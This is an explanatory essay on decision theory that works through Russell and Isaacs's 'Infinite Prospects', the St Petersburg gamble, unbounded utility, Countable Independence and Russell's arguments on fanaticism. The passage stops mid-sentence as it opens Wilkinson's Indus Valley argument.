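# Russell and Isaacs's "Infinite Prospects" and the case against unbounded expected value

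## A lottery ticket with no fair price

*Infinite Prospects* (2020), by Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, is a paper in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. It discusses the St Petersburg gamble, a lottery in which every possible prize is finite but the average prize, on the usual calculation, is infinite. Russell and Isaacs argue that something is wrong with anyone whose preferences give rise to this gamble. Such a person cannot put a price on the gamble, because no definite result is worth exactly as much to her as the gamble is. She also violates infinite versions of the axioms behind the standard theory of choice. Russell and Isaacs still think a rational person may accept infinite value as such.

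### Outcomes, prospects and utility

An outcome is one way things could turn out, specified in every respect that matters to the person choosing. A prospect, also called a gamble or lottery, assigns probabilities to outcomes, possibly to infinitely many of them. Utility measures how good outcomes are by how they trade off against probabilities. In an example from Goodsell's *Unbounded Utility* (2023), an outcome of utility 6 is twice as good as one of utility 3 in the sense that a quarter chance of the first is as good as a half chance of the second, if the alternative in both cases is utility 0. The zero point and the unit are conventional, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

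The expected utility of a prospect is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A coin toss between utility 10 and utility 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the standard theory ranks it equally with a sure 5. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and Leonard Savage in 1954, supported this rule by proving that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms ranks prospects as if by expected utility (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, 2022).

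A utility scale is bounded above if some number exceeds the utility of every outcome. On an unbounded scale, for any chance, however small, some outcome is good enough to make that chance of it worth a given sure good. Every outcome can still have finite utility, just as every whole number is finite although there is no largest one. As Goodsell explains, unbounded utility means that once a chance is named, some finite outcome is good enough for it, whereas a single infinitely good outcome would be worth pursuing at every chance, however small.

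The gamble goes back to a 1713 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli, and the mathematician Gabriel Cramer simplified it in 1728. In the modern version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2ⁿ dollars if the first heads comes on flip n. The expected prize is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on, which is 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, an infinite sum. Yet the player wins just $2 half the time, and no more than $4 three times in four. Cramer, and Daniel Bernoulli after him, answered that each extra dollar matters less the more money one has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, decision theorists now agree that this answer is too narrow, because one can raise the prizes enough to offset the declining value of money, or state them in units of utility. An upper limit on utility prevents this, and Kenneth Arrow, among others, imposed one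 for this reason.

### Why a ceiling looks unreasonable

Some ordinary-looking preferences can't be represented by utilities with an upper bound. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine a man called Methuselah who would give up a sure dollar for any chance of living longer, however small, provided the extra life is long enough. The smaller the chance, the more years he asks for. His preferences don't seem confused. But if he prefers a chance p of n extra years to the dollar, then p times the utility of those years exceeds the utility of the dollar, so the years must have more than 1/p times the dollar's utility. As p shrinks towards zero, 1/p grows without limit, so his utilities have no upper bound.

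Vann McGee, whom Russell and Isaacs quote, makes the same point by asking what a person whose utility has a ceiling would have to prefer. Suppose an endless future is divided into blocks of a thousand years, each utterly happy. Only finitely many blocks can each add as much utility as a Snickers bar does today, since otherwise the total would exceed the ceiling. So there is some date such that the person would give up a thousand happy years beginning after it for a Snickers bar today. If rationality requires a ceiling, it requires everyone to have such a date, and McGee finds it hard to believe that rationality requires so much indifference to one's own distant welfare.

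Russell and Isaacs point out that the Snickers argument assumes the bar adds the same amount of utility whatever the rest of one's future holds. Goodsell has a version that avoids this assumption, because the chocolate appears only in a world with one person in it. Suppose that happy lives add utility up to a ceiling, that n of them already come very close to it, and that a coin toss determines how many people there are. On heads there is one happy person, and on tails 100n people are born. One option gives the person on heads an extra chocolate bar, but on tails lets all but n people die painlessly as babies. The other gives no extra chocolate, but on tails everyone lives happily. If n happy lives come close enough to the ceiling, the other 99n add less utility than the chocolate bar, so expected utility favours the chocolate. Goodsell calls this judgement ridiculous, and it is hard to disagree.

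Russell and Isaacs say that the Snickers preferences "seem weird" and that Methuselah's "seem fine", and that they were quite moved by arguments from such cases before working through their own results. They don't rely on the common intuition that nobody should give up a lot for a tiny chance of a huge reward, because people judge large numbers badly. In one experiment they cite, people were willing to pay no more to save 20,000 birds than others were to save 2,000. Even after making a case against Methuselah, they write, "we're not sure what to think."

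### What should Lin bid?

The example in "Infinite Prospects" is a woman called Lin. She values money linearly, so each extra dollar is worth the same to her however rich she already is. She is risk-neutral, meaning she values a gamble at its expected payout, but Russell and Isaacs assume this only for gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. She also respects statewise dominance, which means she prefers one prospect to another if it turns out at least as well in every state (every way the coin flips could go) and better in some state of positive probability. Lin sees a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble at auction and wonders how much to bid.

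She cannot simply look up the expected value, since her risk-neutrality does not stretch to infinitely many outcomes. What she can do is price a shortened version of the gamble, one that pays nothing if the first n flips all land tails. With a cut-off at three flips, the two compare like this:

| First heads on flip | Probability | Full ticket pays | Shortened ticket pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $2 |
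| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | $0 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $32 | $0 |
| later | 1/32 in all | $64 or more | $0 |

The shortened ticket is worth ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 = 3 dollars to Lin. A ticket cut off after n flips has n terms of one dollar each, so it is worth n dollars. The full ticket never pays less than the shortened one, and it pays more if the first heads comes after flip n, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. By statewise dominance, the full ticket is therefore worth more than n dollars. Since n can be any number, the full ticket is worth more to Lin than any finite sum of money.

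The reasoning so far is familiar, and Russell and Isaacs credit it to Alan Hájek and Harris Nover. Russell and Isaacs then show that the ticket is not worth an infinite amount. Suppose Lin owns something that she values above every finite sum, such as an infinite fortune (if there could be such a thing), a priceless artwork, or true love. If she swapped it for the ticket, she would be certain to receive a finite sum, and whatever that sum was, she would rather have kept what she had. Keeping it therefore dominates swapping, so the ticket is worth less to her than what she already owns.

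So the fair price would have to be better than each finite sum without being better than all of them, which is impossible. Whatever sure thing Lin bids, she either underpays or overpays. (A second St Petersburg ticket might be a fair exchange, but that is another gamble.) Hájek and Nover joke that "all the payoffs are below average," because the gamble is better than anything it can pay.

### Why new outcomes would not help

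Perhaps the world just happens to lack a thing of the right value, as it does for some ordinary bets. A bet that pays one dollar if a fair die lands on six is worth a sixth of a dollar to Lin, and no mint makes a coin for that amount. But one could imagine such a coin and place it in her ranking, between the things worth less and the things worth more, without changing the rest of the ranking.

Russell and Isaacs turn this thought into the Extended Outcome Principle. Informally, it requires that one can always add imaginary outcomes to the real ones, and extend the person's preferences to cover them, so that every prospect is worth exactly as much as some outcome. The extended preferences must still be risk-neutral in finite cases and respect dominance.

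Lin's preferences violate the principle. If a new outcome, s, were exactly as good as the ticket, it would be better than $2, $4, $8 and every other prize, because the ticket is. Having s for sure would then be better than the ticket however the coin lands, so by dominance s would be better than the ticket, not equal to it. No outcome can therefore be exactly as good as the ticket. The argument doesn't apply to the sixth-of-a-dollar coin because the die bet has a prize above its price as well as one below, while the St Petersburg ticket has no prize above its price.

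### Exotic utilities

Ordinary real numbers cannot express the value of the gamble, and no richer number system can be used to represent Lin's preferences in the natural way, which is to assign each outcome a utility, combine utilities with probabilities by some formula, and rank prospects by the result. Russell and Isaacs argue that if this worked, the new utilities could themselves serve as imaginary outcomes, and Lin's preferences would satisfy the Extended Outcome Principle, which they violate.

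They give the example of Chen and Rubio's *Surreal Decisions* (2020), which draws utilities from the surreal numbers. This system, invented by John Conway, contains all the real numbers and many infinite and infinitely small ones. Its great advantage is that its infinite numbers obey normal arithmetic. If infinite utility is written as ∞, a coin toss between infinite utility and nothing has the same expected value as a toss between infinite utility and 10,000, although the second is obviously better. If it is written as the surreal number ω, the tosses are worth 0.5ω and 0.5ω + 5,000, so the second ranks higher, as it should.

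Chen and Rubio limit their theory to finitely many states and leave cases like St Petersburg to later work, so Russell and Isaacs have not refuted anything Chen and Rubio proved. The argument about s does rule out extending the theory to cover Lin. The surreal numbers include infinities smaller than ω, such as ω/2 and √ω, but a sure outcome with any of these utilities is still better than every prize the ticket could pay ($2, $4, $8 and so on), so it is better than the ticket.

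Toby Ord (2025) has since proposed an infinite value for this gamble in *Evaluating the Infinite*. He uses the hyperreal numbers, another system with infinite members, in which an unending list of ordinary numbers can stand for a single number. The list 1, 2, 3, 4, … stands for ω. To evaluate an infinite sum, Ord takes the list of its running totals as the answer, so 1 + 1 + 1 + … comes to ω. For the St Petersburg gamble, he goes up the scale of utility one unit at a time and adds what each level contributes. Levels 2, 4, 8 and so on contribute 1 each, and the others contribute nothing. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, and the nth is log₂ n rounded down. The gamble is therefore worth log₂ ω rounded down, which is more than any finite number but less than any fixed fraction of ω. A one-half chance of getting the ticket is worth half as much, as one would hope.

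The figure depends on the order of adding. If one adds flip by flip instead, each flip contributes 1 and the gamble comes to ω, which is infinitely more. Ord acknowledges this in a footnote. But if one accepts his order, what would a sure outcome worth log₂ ω be like?

Ord's paper contains something close to an example. Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that a civilisation with limited energy could live for ever by hibernating for longer and longer stretches between fixed periods of activity, and Ord thinks the value of such a future may be on the order of log ω. The match is exact if the future contains one unit of good at times 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and nothing in between. Its running totals are then 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, the same list as before. On Ord's valuation, a person should be indifferent between this endless future and the ticket. Yet anyone who swaps the future for the ticket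 knows that she will win only a finite prize, and that she would have done better to refuse.

Ord sees the difficulty and credits it to Russell and Isaacs. He considers denying that a sure outcome can have one of these smaller infinite values, which would place the ticket above everything finite and below everything infinite, where Lin places it. But then the ticket would have a value that no outcome could have, as Russell and Isaacs said. It would also undermine Ord's aim of treating chance, time and space by one method, since futures like Dyson's do get such values. His best guess is that in infinite cases we should abandon the principle that a prospect is never worth more than every one of its possible outcomes. He grants that this is a drawback. In Lin's terms, he gives up the use of dominance that kept the ticket below true love. This is awkward for him because he recommends the hyperreals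 partly because they preserve statewise dominance in Pascal's wager, where ∞ does not.

### Is Lin irrational?

A person can have a definite ranking without a number for everything in it. Lin ranks the ticket above every sum of money and below true love, and she would prefer a ticket that paid a dollar more in every state. Some decision theories work this way. Mark Colyvan's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, takes the difference between two gambles' payoffs in each state, weights it by the state's probability and adds up the results. On his theory, the ticket with the extra dollar is exactly one dollar better, although neither ticket has a price. Russell and Isaacs therefore call the failure of the Extended Outcome Principle bad news for certain decision theorists but "not obviously bad news for Lin."

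James Joyce, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it absurd to prefer a wager to every one of its payoffs if one values wagers only as a means to those payoffs. Goodsell agrees that this is strange, since whoever takes the gamble is certain to be disappointed, but keeps unbounded utility and rejects the Countable Sure Thing Principle, the infinite axiom on which Russell and Isaacs base their main case. If Lin wins the auction for $20, she will be disappointed by whatever her ticket pays, but she will have bought something she values at more than $20. The argument about prices does not show that she had a better option.

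## Two tickets and a trade that ends in a sure loss

To find a case in which Lin passes up a better option, Russell and Isaacs continue her story past the auction, where she has won a St Petersburg ticket, ticket A. She then sees a post from the owner of ticket B, for a St Petersburg gamble with the same prizes and probabilities but a different coin. Ticket B has bad emotional associations for its owner, who offers to swap it for Lin's ticket and pay her $100. The round trip to Long Beach for the swap would cost Lin $50, leaving her with ticket B plus $50. She prefers that to ticket A, so she goes.

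On the porch, she reads on her phone that coin B first landed heads on the fourth flip, so ticket B pays $16. The swap would now bring her $116, but ticket A, whose result she doesn't know, is still worth more to her than any finite sum. She therefore goes home without swapping, with the same ticket she had that morning and $50 less.

The number 16 makes no difference. If the first heads had come on flip 40, ticket B would have paid more than a trillion dollars, and Lin would still have turned back, because that sum is finite. However the coins landed, she was going to make the trip, keep her ticket, and end up $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home. So staying at home dominates her plan, and no other plan open to her dominates staying at home.

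The story assumes that Lin prefers B plus $50 to A. If she doesn't, A is at least as good to her as B plus $50, so she prefers A plus $50 to B. The same story then works with the tickets swapped.

A more careful Lin would foresee all this and stay home, so Russell and Isaacs offer a variant in which the owner of ticket B is coming to see her and will stay away only if she pays $50. If they meet, the owner will first tell her what ticket A has won, and then offer her ticket B in exchange for ticket A and $100. Lin knows that once she hears A has won some finite sum, she will want B even at that price. A meeting would therefore leave her with B minus $100, which she now considers worse than A minus $50, so she pays the $50. But she could have let the owner come, heard what A had won, and kept ticket A without paying anything.

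### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

In both stories, Lin's preferences before she learns something don't match the preferences she is certain to have afterwards. Savage had a principle against this. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, quotes Savage's example of a businessman who is considering buying a property and thinks the next presidential election is relevant. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy, even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage wrote that, with one possible exception, he knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance."

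Savage's principle covers questions with finitely many answers. Russell and Isaacs extend it to questions with infinitely many answers that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, provided that exactly one answer is true and each has a positive probability. Under their Countable Sure Thing Principle, if one option is at least as good as another given each answer, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better given some answer, it is better overall.

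Lin cannot satisfy this. If she learned on which flip coin A first lands heads, ticket A would be worth a definite finite sum, and ticket B, still unresolved, would be worth more. This holds whichever flip it is, so by the principle B is better than A. The same reasoning about coin B shows that A is better than B. Lin would therefore have to strictly prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible. Calling the tickets incomparable would not help, because each step compares an unresolved ticket with a sum of money, and she has already ranked those.

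She never violates statewise dominance. The two tickets pay the same amount with probability 1/3, and each pays more than the other with probability 1/3, so neither dominates. Unlike dominance, the Countable Sure Thing Principle also applies when the answer to the question leaves one of the options uncertain, as the news about coin B leaves ticket A uncertain. Statewise dominance is the special case in which the answer settles what both options pay. A person can therefore accept dominance, as Lin does, and consistently reject the stronger principle.

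### The case for extending Savage's principle

Savage's principle protects people from losses like Lin's, which is one reason to accept it. Under idealised conditions, where people can always tell exactly what they have learned, someone who obeys the principle never ends up with a dominated plan, and anyone who breaks it would end up with one in some situation. Russell and Isaacs point out that the same holds for the countable version once people can learn the answers to questions with infinitely many possible answers. They consider such questions normal. For example, before you look out of the window, you have no finite list of everything that might be outside.

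Preferences like Lin's also make information unwelcome. I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by getting free information before she decides, but Lin does expect to do worse. Before the trip to Long Beach, she would rather commit to the swap than base her decision on the news about coin B, and in the second story she pays $50 to avoid hearing what her own ticket has won. If she does commit to the swap, she knows she will regret it as soon as she learns what B pays. Frank Arntzenius has argued that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, a rule he named "Piaf's maxim" after the singer.

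Arntzenius supports the maxim with a case about advice. Suppose a friend shares all your beliefs and values, then learns something he may not tell you, though he may tell you what to do. Surely you should do what he says. A friend of Lin's who knows the result of coin B will tell her to keep ticket A, and before the trip she would ignore him. If she has a second friend who knows only the result of coin A, he is certain to tell her to take ticket B. Both friends know more than Lin and want exactly what she wants, yet they give her opposite advice however the coins land.

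Russell and Isaacs don't claim that everyone must accept this argument. The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects Savage's principle even for finite questions, and concedes that on her view more information is not always better. Russell and Isaacs are addressing the larger group who accept the finite principle for reasons like these, since the same reasons apply to the infinite one. They acknowledge that some other defences of the finite principle are harder to extend, including those based on how a policy does in the long run.

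### Replies on Lin's behalf

Some philosophers hold that rationality governs a person only at a single time. On this "time-slice" view, Lin in the morning and Lin on the porch are like two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who can each choose rationally and still produce a result that is bad for both, so there is no mistake for a principle to correct. Russell and Isaacs answer that this view, if right, also defeats the dominated-plans argument for Savage's finite principle. They add that the argument may not need rules about conduct over time, because one can ask which plans Lin endorses now, whatever she does later.

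Another way out is resolute choice: Lin could settle on the swap before she leaves and go through with it even when it starts to look bad. She would then trade a ticket that she values above every finite sum for $116. Russell and Isaacs think this amounts to "giving up", because decision theory would guide her in one very special decision and in none that follow.

Arntzenius and colleagues argue that rationality does not always require people to choose dominant options in infinite cases. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. She is better off taking any given piece, whatever she does about the rest. If she takes finitely many of the others, one more gives her extra apple without a penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled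 anyway. But if she applies this reasoning to every piece, she takes them all and is expelled.

The example is convincing, but it doesn't fit Lin's case. Any selection Eve could make is worse than some other selection, so one can hardly blame her for picking one that she could have improved on. Lin could have stayed at home, and no other option dominated that. Russell and Isaacs appeal only to the rule that one should not choose a plan dominated by an undominated plan. Lin also makes just two decisions, whether to go and whether to swap, and the only infinity in her story is the number of possible results of the coin.

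Arntzenius and colleagues have another example that is much closer to hers, with two tickets, A and B. Their dollar values are always powers of two, and one is worth twice as much as the other. Given the value of either ticket, the other is worth double with probability 3/7 and half with probability 4/7. (If the known ticket is worth $1, the other is worth $2 for certain.) In the first round you learn what A is worth and may pay a cent to receive the difference B minus A. If A is worth $4, the expected value of B is about $4.57, so you pay. Someone then erases your memory of A's value, tells you B's value, and offers you A minus B for another cent. By the same reasoning you pay again. The two differences cancel, and you have lost two cents.

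In their view you have not been irrational in either round. You lost money because you could not bind your later self, and a rational person should welcome the ability to do so. They illustrate this by replacing the two rounds with two friends in separate rooms. The friends share their winnings and have no conflict of interest, but they still lose the two cents unless they can commit themselves beforehand. Russell and Isaacs reply that this is the time-slice view again, and that it has nothing to do with infinity. If it excuses the person who pays twice, it also excuses people who lose money by violating the finite principle. I think they are right about that, so only someone willing to give up the corresponding argument in finite cases can use this defence.

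Goodsell, who gives up only the countable principle, proves that unbounded utility is consistent with a complete ranking of all prospects, with Savage's finite principle, with statewise dominance, and with treating two gambles as equally good when they offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. The core of the proof is to cap all utilities at some number, compare the gambles' expected utilities under the cap, and see which stays ahead as the cap rises. Lin can therefore keep her preferences without contradicting these axioms. But she still loses the taxi fare, because on Goodsell's axioms B plus $50 is better than A, and A is better than any finite sum.

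Goodsell's approach has a further drawback. Suppose a gamble pays 1 unit of utility with probability 1/2, 2 units with probability 1/4, 3 units with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected utility is exactly 2. Under any cap, though, its expected utility is less than 2, so a person can satisfy all of Goodsell's axioms and still rank the gamble below a sure 2. He accepts this and concludes that the rule of maximising expected utility is doubtful for gambles with infinitely many outcomes, even when their expected utility is finite.

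### Gambles better than anything they can pay

The underlying problem is easier to see if one ignores coins and states and considers only the probability of each outcome. A mixture of prospects then uses a random device to decide which prospect a person gets. Countable Independence is the counterpart of the Countable Sure Thing Principle for such mixtures. Suppose one mixture gives prospects X₁, X₂, X₃, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, …, and another gives Y₁, Y₂, Y₃, … with the same probabilities. Under Countable Independence, if each Y is at least as good as the corresponding X, the second mixture is at least as good as the first, and if some Y with a positive probability is also better than its X, the second mixture is better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom is the same condition for finite mixtures.

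Russell and Isaacs call a prospect improper if it is better than every outcome it could have, or worse than every one. Countable Independence rules out such prospects, and the proof is short:

1. Let X give outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, …, and suppose X is better than each of them.
2. X is a mixture of x₁, x₂, x₃, … with those probabilities.
3. X is also a mixture of X, X, X, … with those probabilities, since getting X whatever the random device shows is just getting X.
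4. Each part of the mixture in step 3 is better than the corresponding part in step 2, so by Countable Independence X is better than X, which is impossible.

The same proof works in reverse if X is worse than all its outcomes. Savage had already adopted an axiom, P7, that places the value of a prospect between the values of its outcomes. Goodsell notes that Savage recognised that this axiom conflicts with unbounded utility.

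One response in online debate about these results is that "X is better than X" shows where the sure thing principle stops applying, so we should keep the principle but exempt gambles that are better than all their possible results. People developed the rules of decision theory for well-behaved cases, and it would not be surprising if some needed adjusting for stranger ones. The exemption blocks the proof, but it gives Lin no reason to be content with her trip to Long Beach, and the principle was meant to keep people from making trips like that.

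### Infinite value without endless doubling

If Countable Independence excludes the St Petersburg gamble, it must also exclude the preferences that generate the gamble. Relative to a baseline Z that is worse than X, Y is at least twice as good as X if a fair coin toss between Y and Z is at least as good as X for certain. Russell and Isaacs's condition, Limitedness, is that no infinite sequence of prospects has each at least twice as good as the one before, relative to a fixed baseline. Lin violates Limitedness with $2, $4, $8 and so on, taking $0 as the baseline. For anyone who violates it, a mixture that gives the nth prospect in the sequence with probability 1/2ⁿ is better than every prospect in the sequence.

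The proposed exemption for improper gambles has a gap because the condition concerns prospects as well as outcomes. Russell and Isaacs construct preferences under which no gamble is better than all its outcomes, but some gambles form an endless doubling sequence. These preferences violate Countable Independence even though they contain no improper gambles to exempt.

Limitedness is different from a ceiling on utility. Russell and Isaacs show this with the example of Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park, or stay at home. For her the aquarium is infinitely better than the park, in the sense that she prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park. She compares two prospects by their chances of the aquarium, and considers the chances of the park only to break a tie. Real-number utilities can't represent these preferences, because if home is worth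 0 and the park is worth 1, the aquarium must be worth more than every real number.

Yet Maggie cannot keep doubling her chances forever. Suppose she starts with a 10% chance of the park and otherwise stays at home. She can double that to 20%, 40% and 80%, but no further, because no probability exceeds 100%. She can then switch to a 10% chance of the aquarium, which is infinitely better, and double that to 80%, where she must stop again. Starting from a smaller chance would give her more steps, but always a finite number. Her preferences therefore satisfy Limitedness even though she values one outcome infinitely more than another.

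She could not have an endless series of outings, each infinitely better than the last. A gamble with a positive chance of each outing would be better than any of them, because its chance of the next outing would always outweigh the certainty of the one before. Here the sizes of the probabilities don't matter, as long as they are all positive.

Russell proved a general representation theorem for preferences like Maggie's. Each outcome gets a sequence of numbers between −1 and 1 instead of a single utility. The aquarium could be (1, 0), the park (0, 1) and home (0, 0). To evaluate prospects, one takes the expected value at each place in the sequence, then ranks two prospects by the first place where they differ. A coin toss between the aquarium and home comes to (0.5, 0), which beats the park's (0, 1) because its first number is higher. The sequences can be infinitely long, and can even continue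 past an infinite sequence into further places, but they always have a first place. So one may care infinitely more about each day's happiness than the next day's, for ever, but not infinitely more about each day's than the previous day's. Russell and Isaacs find this structure surprising, and say they have no hope of supporting it by direct appeal to intuition.

Their Equivalence Theorem connects it with everything else. For any complete and transitive ranking of prospects, these four conditions are equivalent:

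- The ranking satisfies Countable Independence.
- It satisfies the Extended Outcome Principle, the requirement that one could add imaginary outcomes so that every prospect has an exact price.
- It satisfies Limitedness and the ordinary, finite Independence axiom.
- Ordered sequences of bounded utilities, compared in Russell's way, can represent it.

The theorem implies that anyone whose ranking leaves a prospect without a possible price also violates Countable Independence, and so is open to the kind of loss that Lin suffered. Her inability to price her ticket is therefore a problem for her, though it had looked like one for theorists who wanted to assign the ticket a utility.

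Allowing infinite value does little to help someone who wants only finite goods, but wants them without limit. Russell notes that if no prospect is infinitely better than another, Countable Independence holds exactly when bounded real utilities can represent the ranking. Utility then has a ceiling again, which implies that Methuselah is irrational, since he would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough life. The arguments from regret and dominated plans may support the finite and infinite principles equally well, but only the infinite principle implies that Methuselah is irrational, so someone could find the arguments equally good in both cases and still be less confident of the infinite principle.

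Russell and Isaacs see the appeal of this. They worry that dismissing Lin's losses would undermine orthodox decision theory altogether, and they also think it "entirely reasonable" to be suspicious of both of their infinite principles. On the other side, they are moved most by a version of the Methuselah argument in which the good at stake is saving large numbers of other people from harm. They find an apparent conflict between rationality and morality even more troubling than one between rationality and prudence.

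## Lotteries over distant lives and Russell's case on fanaticism

Methuselah's willingness to give things up for tiny chances of a very long life has a moral counterpart, in which other people's lives are at stake. Suppose a charity can either save one person for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving some enormous number. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, examines Fanaticism, the principle that for any finite good and any positive probability, some finite good is so large that this chance of it is better than the first good for certain. Fanaticism implies that the charity's gamble is better if the number is large enough. Negative Fanaticism is the corresponding principle that for any finite loss and any positive probability, some finite loss is so bad that this chance of it is worse than the first loss for certain. "Better" here means morally better, regardless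 of what anyone prefers.

Fanaticism requires neither totalism, the view that a world's value is the total welfare in it, nor the rule of maximising expected value, though people usually arrive at it by combining the two. Wilkinson (2020) points out in *In defense of fanaticism* that if average welfare matters instead of the total, one blissful life can raise the average without limit provided it lasts long enough. Lara Buchak's theory of risk lets a cautious person count a small chance of a prize for less than its expected value. But the chance still counts for something, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) observe in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, so a large enough prize makes up for the discount unless utility has a ceiling.

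### Trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person whom God has given a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a tenth of a percent, so each looks worth taking. After accepting 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in a billion trillion of getting any extra life, and dies that night.

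There are three ways to respond. One can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and Russell calls Fanaticism. One can be timid and hold that, at some point, no increase in the prize makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Or one can deny that betterness is transitive and hold that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave non-transitivity to others, and Russell assumes that betterness is transitive.

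Timidity is harder to accept than it may seem. Suppose a timid theory implies that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number. A machine will save 1,000 people if someone draws a golden ticket, and the chance of that is 10%. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 people instead, with a 1% risk of a fault that would reduce the number to 999. This is surely an improvement. The next upgrade raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such upgrades, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people, but saves nobody if there is a fault. The timid theory implies that this is no better than the original machine, so it must reject at least one of the upgrades.

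### Lives in another galaxy

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timidity makes our choices depend on what happens in places we cannot affect. Suppose a big project has a 99.9% chance of creating 9,000 happy lives in our galaxy, while a small project has a 0.1% chance of creating 1,000. Suppose also that, whichever we choose, 1,000 happy people will exist in a distant galaxy in exactly the cases where the big project would succeed.

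| | Probability 99.9% | Probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Big project | 9,000 | 0 |
| Small project | 0 | 1,000 |
| Distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 |
| Big project + distant galaxy | 10,000 | 0 |
| Small project + distant galaxy | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The big project is clearly better than the small one. By Separability, a shared background prospect elsewhere does not affect which of two prospects is better, so the big project is still better when we include the distant galaxy. The last two rows, a 99.9% chance of 10,000 lives and a certainty of 1,000, are the devil's first trade with lives in place of years. The same construction with other numbers covers every later trade. So if only the number of happy lives matters, Separability implies that each trade is an improvement, and by transitivity a tiny chance of enough lives is better than 1,000 for certain.

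### Adding up two lotteries

Russell shows that Separability itself leads to a contradiction if only the number of happy lives matters. Let W be a St Petersburg lottery with happy lives as its prizes: 2, 4, 8 and so on. Let X and Y be lotteries that each create 1, 3, 7 and so on with the same probabilities. W is better than X and better than Y by Stochastic Dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it statewise dominates some rearrangement of the other with the same probabilities. For example, we can rearrange X so that it always creates exactly one life fewer than W.

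Russell uses a bonus coin to arrange X and Y differently. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes.

| Bonus coin | W's coin first lands heads on flip | Probability | W | X | Y | X + Y | W + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads | 2 | 1/8 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
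| Heads | 3 | 1/16 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Tails | 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails | 2 | 1/8 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails | 3 | 1/16 | 8 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

Suppose W takes place both here and in a distant galaxy. Replacing the W here with X makes things worse, by Separability, and replacing the distant W with Y makes them worse again. So W + W is better than X + Y. But the two combinations create the same number of lives in every state, so they must be equally good.

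Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved the underlying result in 2009, and Goodsell applied it to population ethics in 2021. Seidenfeld and his colleagues concluded that two gambles can differ in value even if they give the same outcomes the same probabilities. Russell finds this untenable here, because the only difference between X and its rearrangement is which coin flips settle the result. Goodsell adds that on such a view, how two gambles compare can depend on how a coin would have landed if someone had tossed it, which is obscure at best.

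Goodsell describes a case in which Separability fails. God tosses a coin until it lands tails, on toss n, and then presses either a red or a blue button at random. You must decide which button will create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter. A representative of Saturn has already set the blue button to create 2ⁿ people on Saturn. Assume all these people would have good lives. If you choose red, exactly one planet gets its people; if you choose blue, either both do or neither does. Blue therefore gives a 1/2 chance of nobody, a 1/4 chance of four people, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on. Red gives the same chances of four, eight and so on, but a 1/2 chance of two people instead of nobody. By Stochastic Dominance you should choose red, although the colour would not matter if Saturn's representative had done nothing.

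One repair is to restrict Separability to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. The restricted principle is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and is enough for Beckstead and Thomas's argument, since their distant galaxy has only two possible outcomes. But Russell suspects that any reason to believe it supports the unrestricted principle equally well. If distant lives are irrelevant because our choice doesn't affect them, it is hard to see why the number of possible outcomes would matter.

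The other repair keeps Separability in full and gives up Compensation, the assumption that enough good elsewhere can always offset a loss here. Perhaps the value of each galaxy has a ceiling, so that adding happy lives to a galaxy near its ceiling cannot make up for losing many in another. Russell's model of this has one bounded utility for what happens nearby and another for what happens far away, and it ranks prospects by the expected sum. The sum is also bounded, so Fanaticism is false in the model. Stochastic Dominance and full Separability rule out Fanaticism beyond this model too, provided that outcomes are comparable and that near and far places can contain equally valuable things, because Fanaticism would then restore enough of Compensation to recreate the contradiction. So only the restricted form of Separability supports Fanaticism.

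### The Indus Valley argument

Wilkinson's argument doesn't use Separability. It concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know even less than they do about ancient Egypt, and it has three steps:

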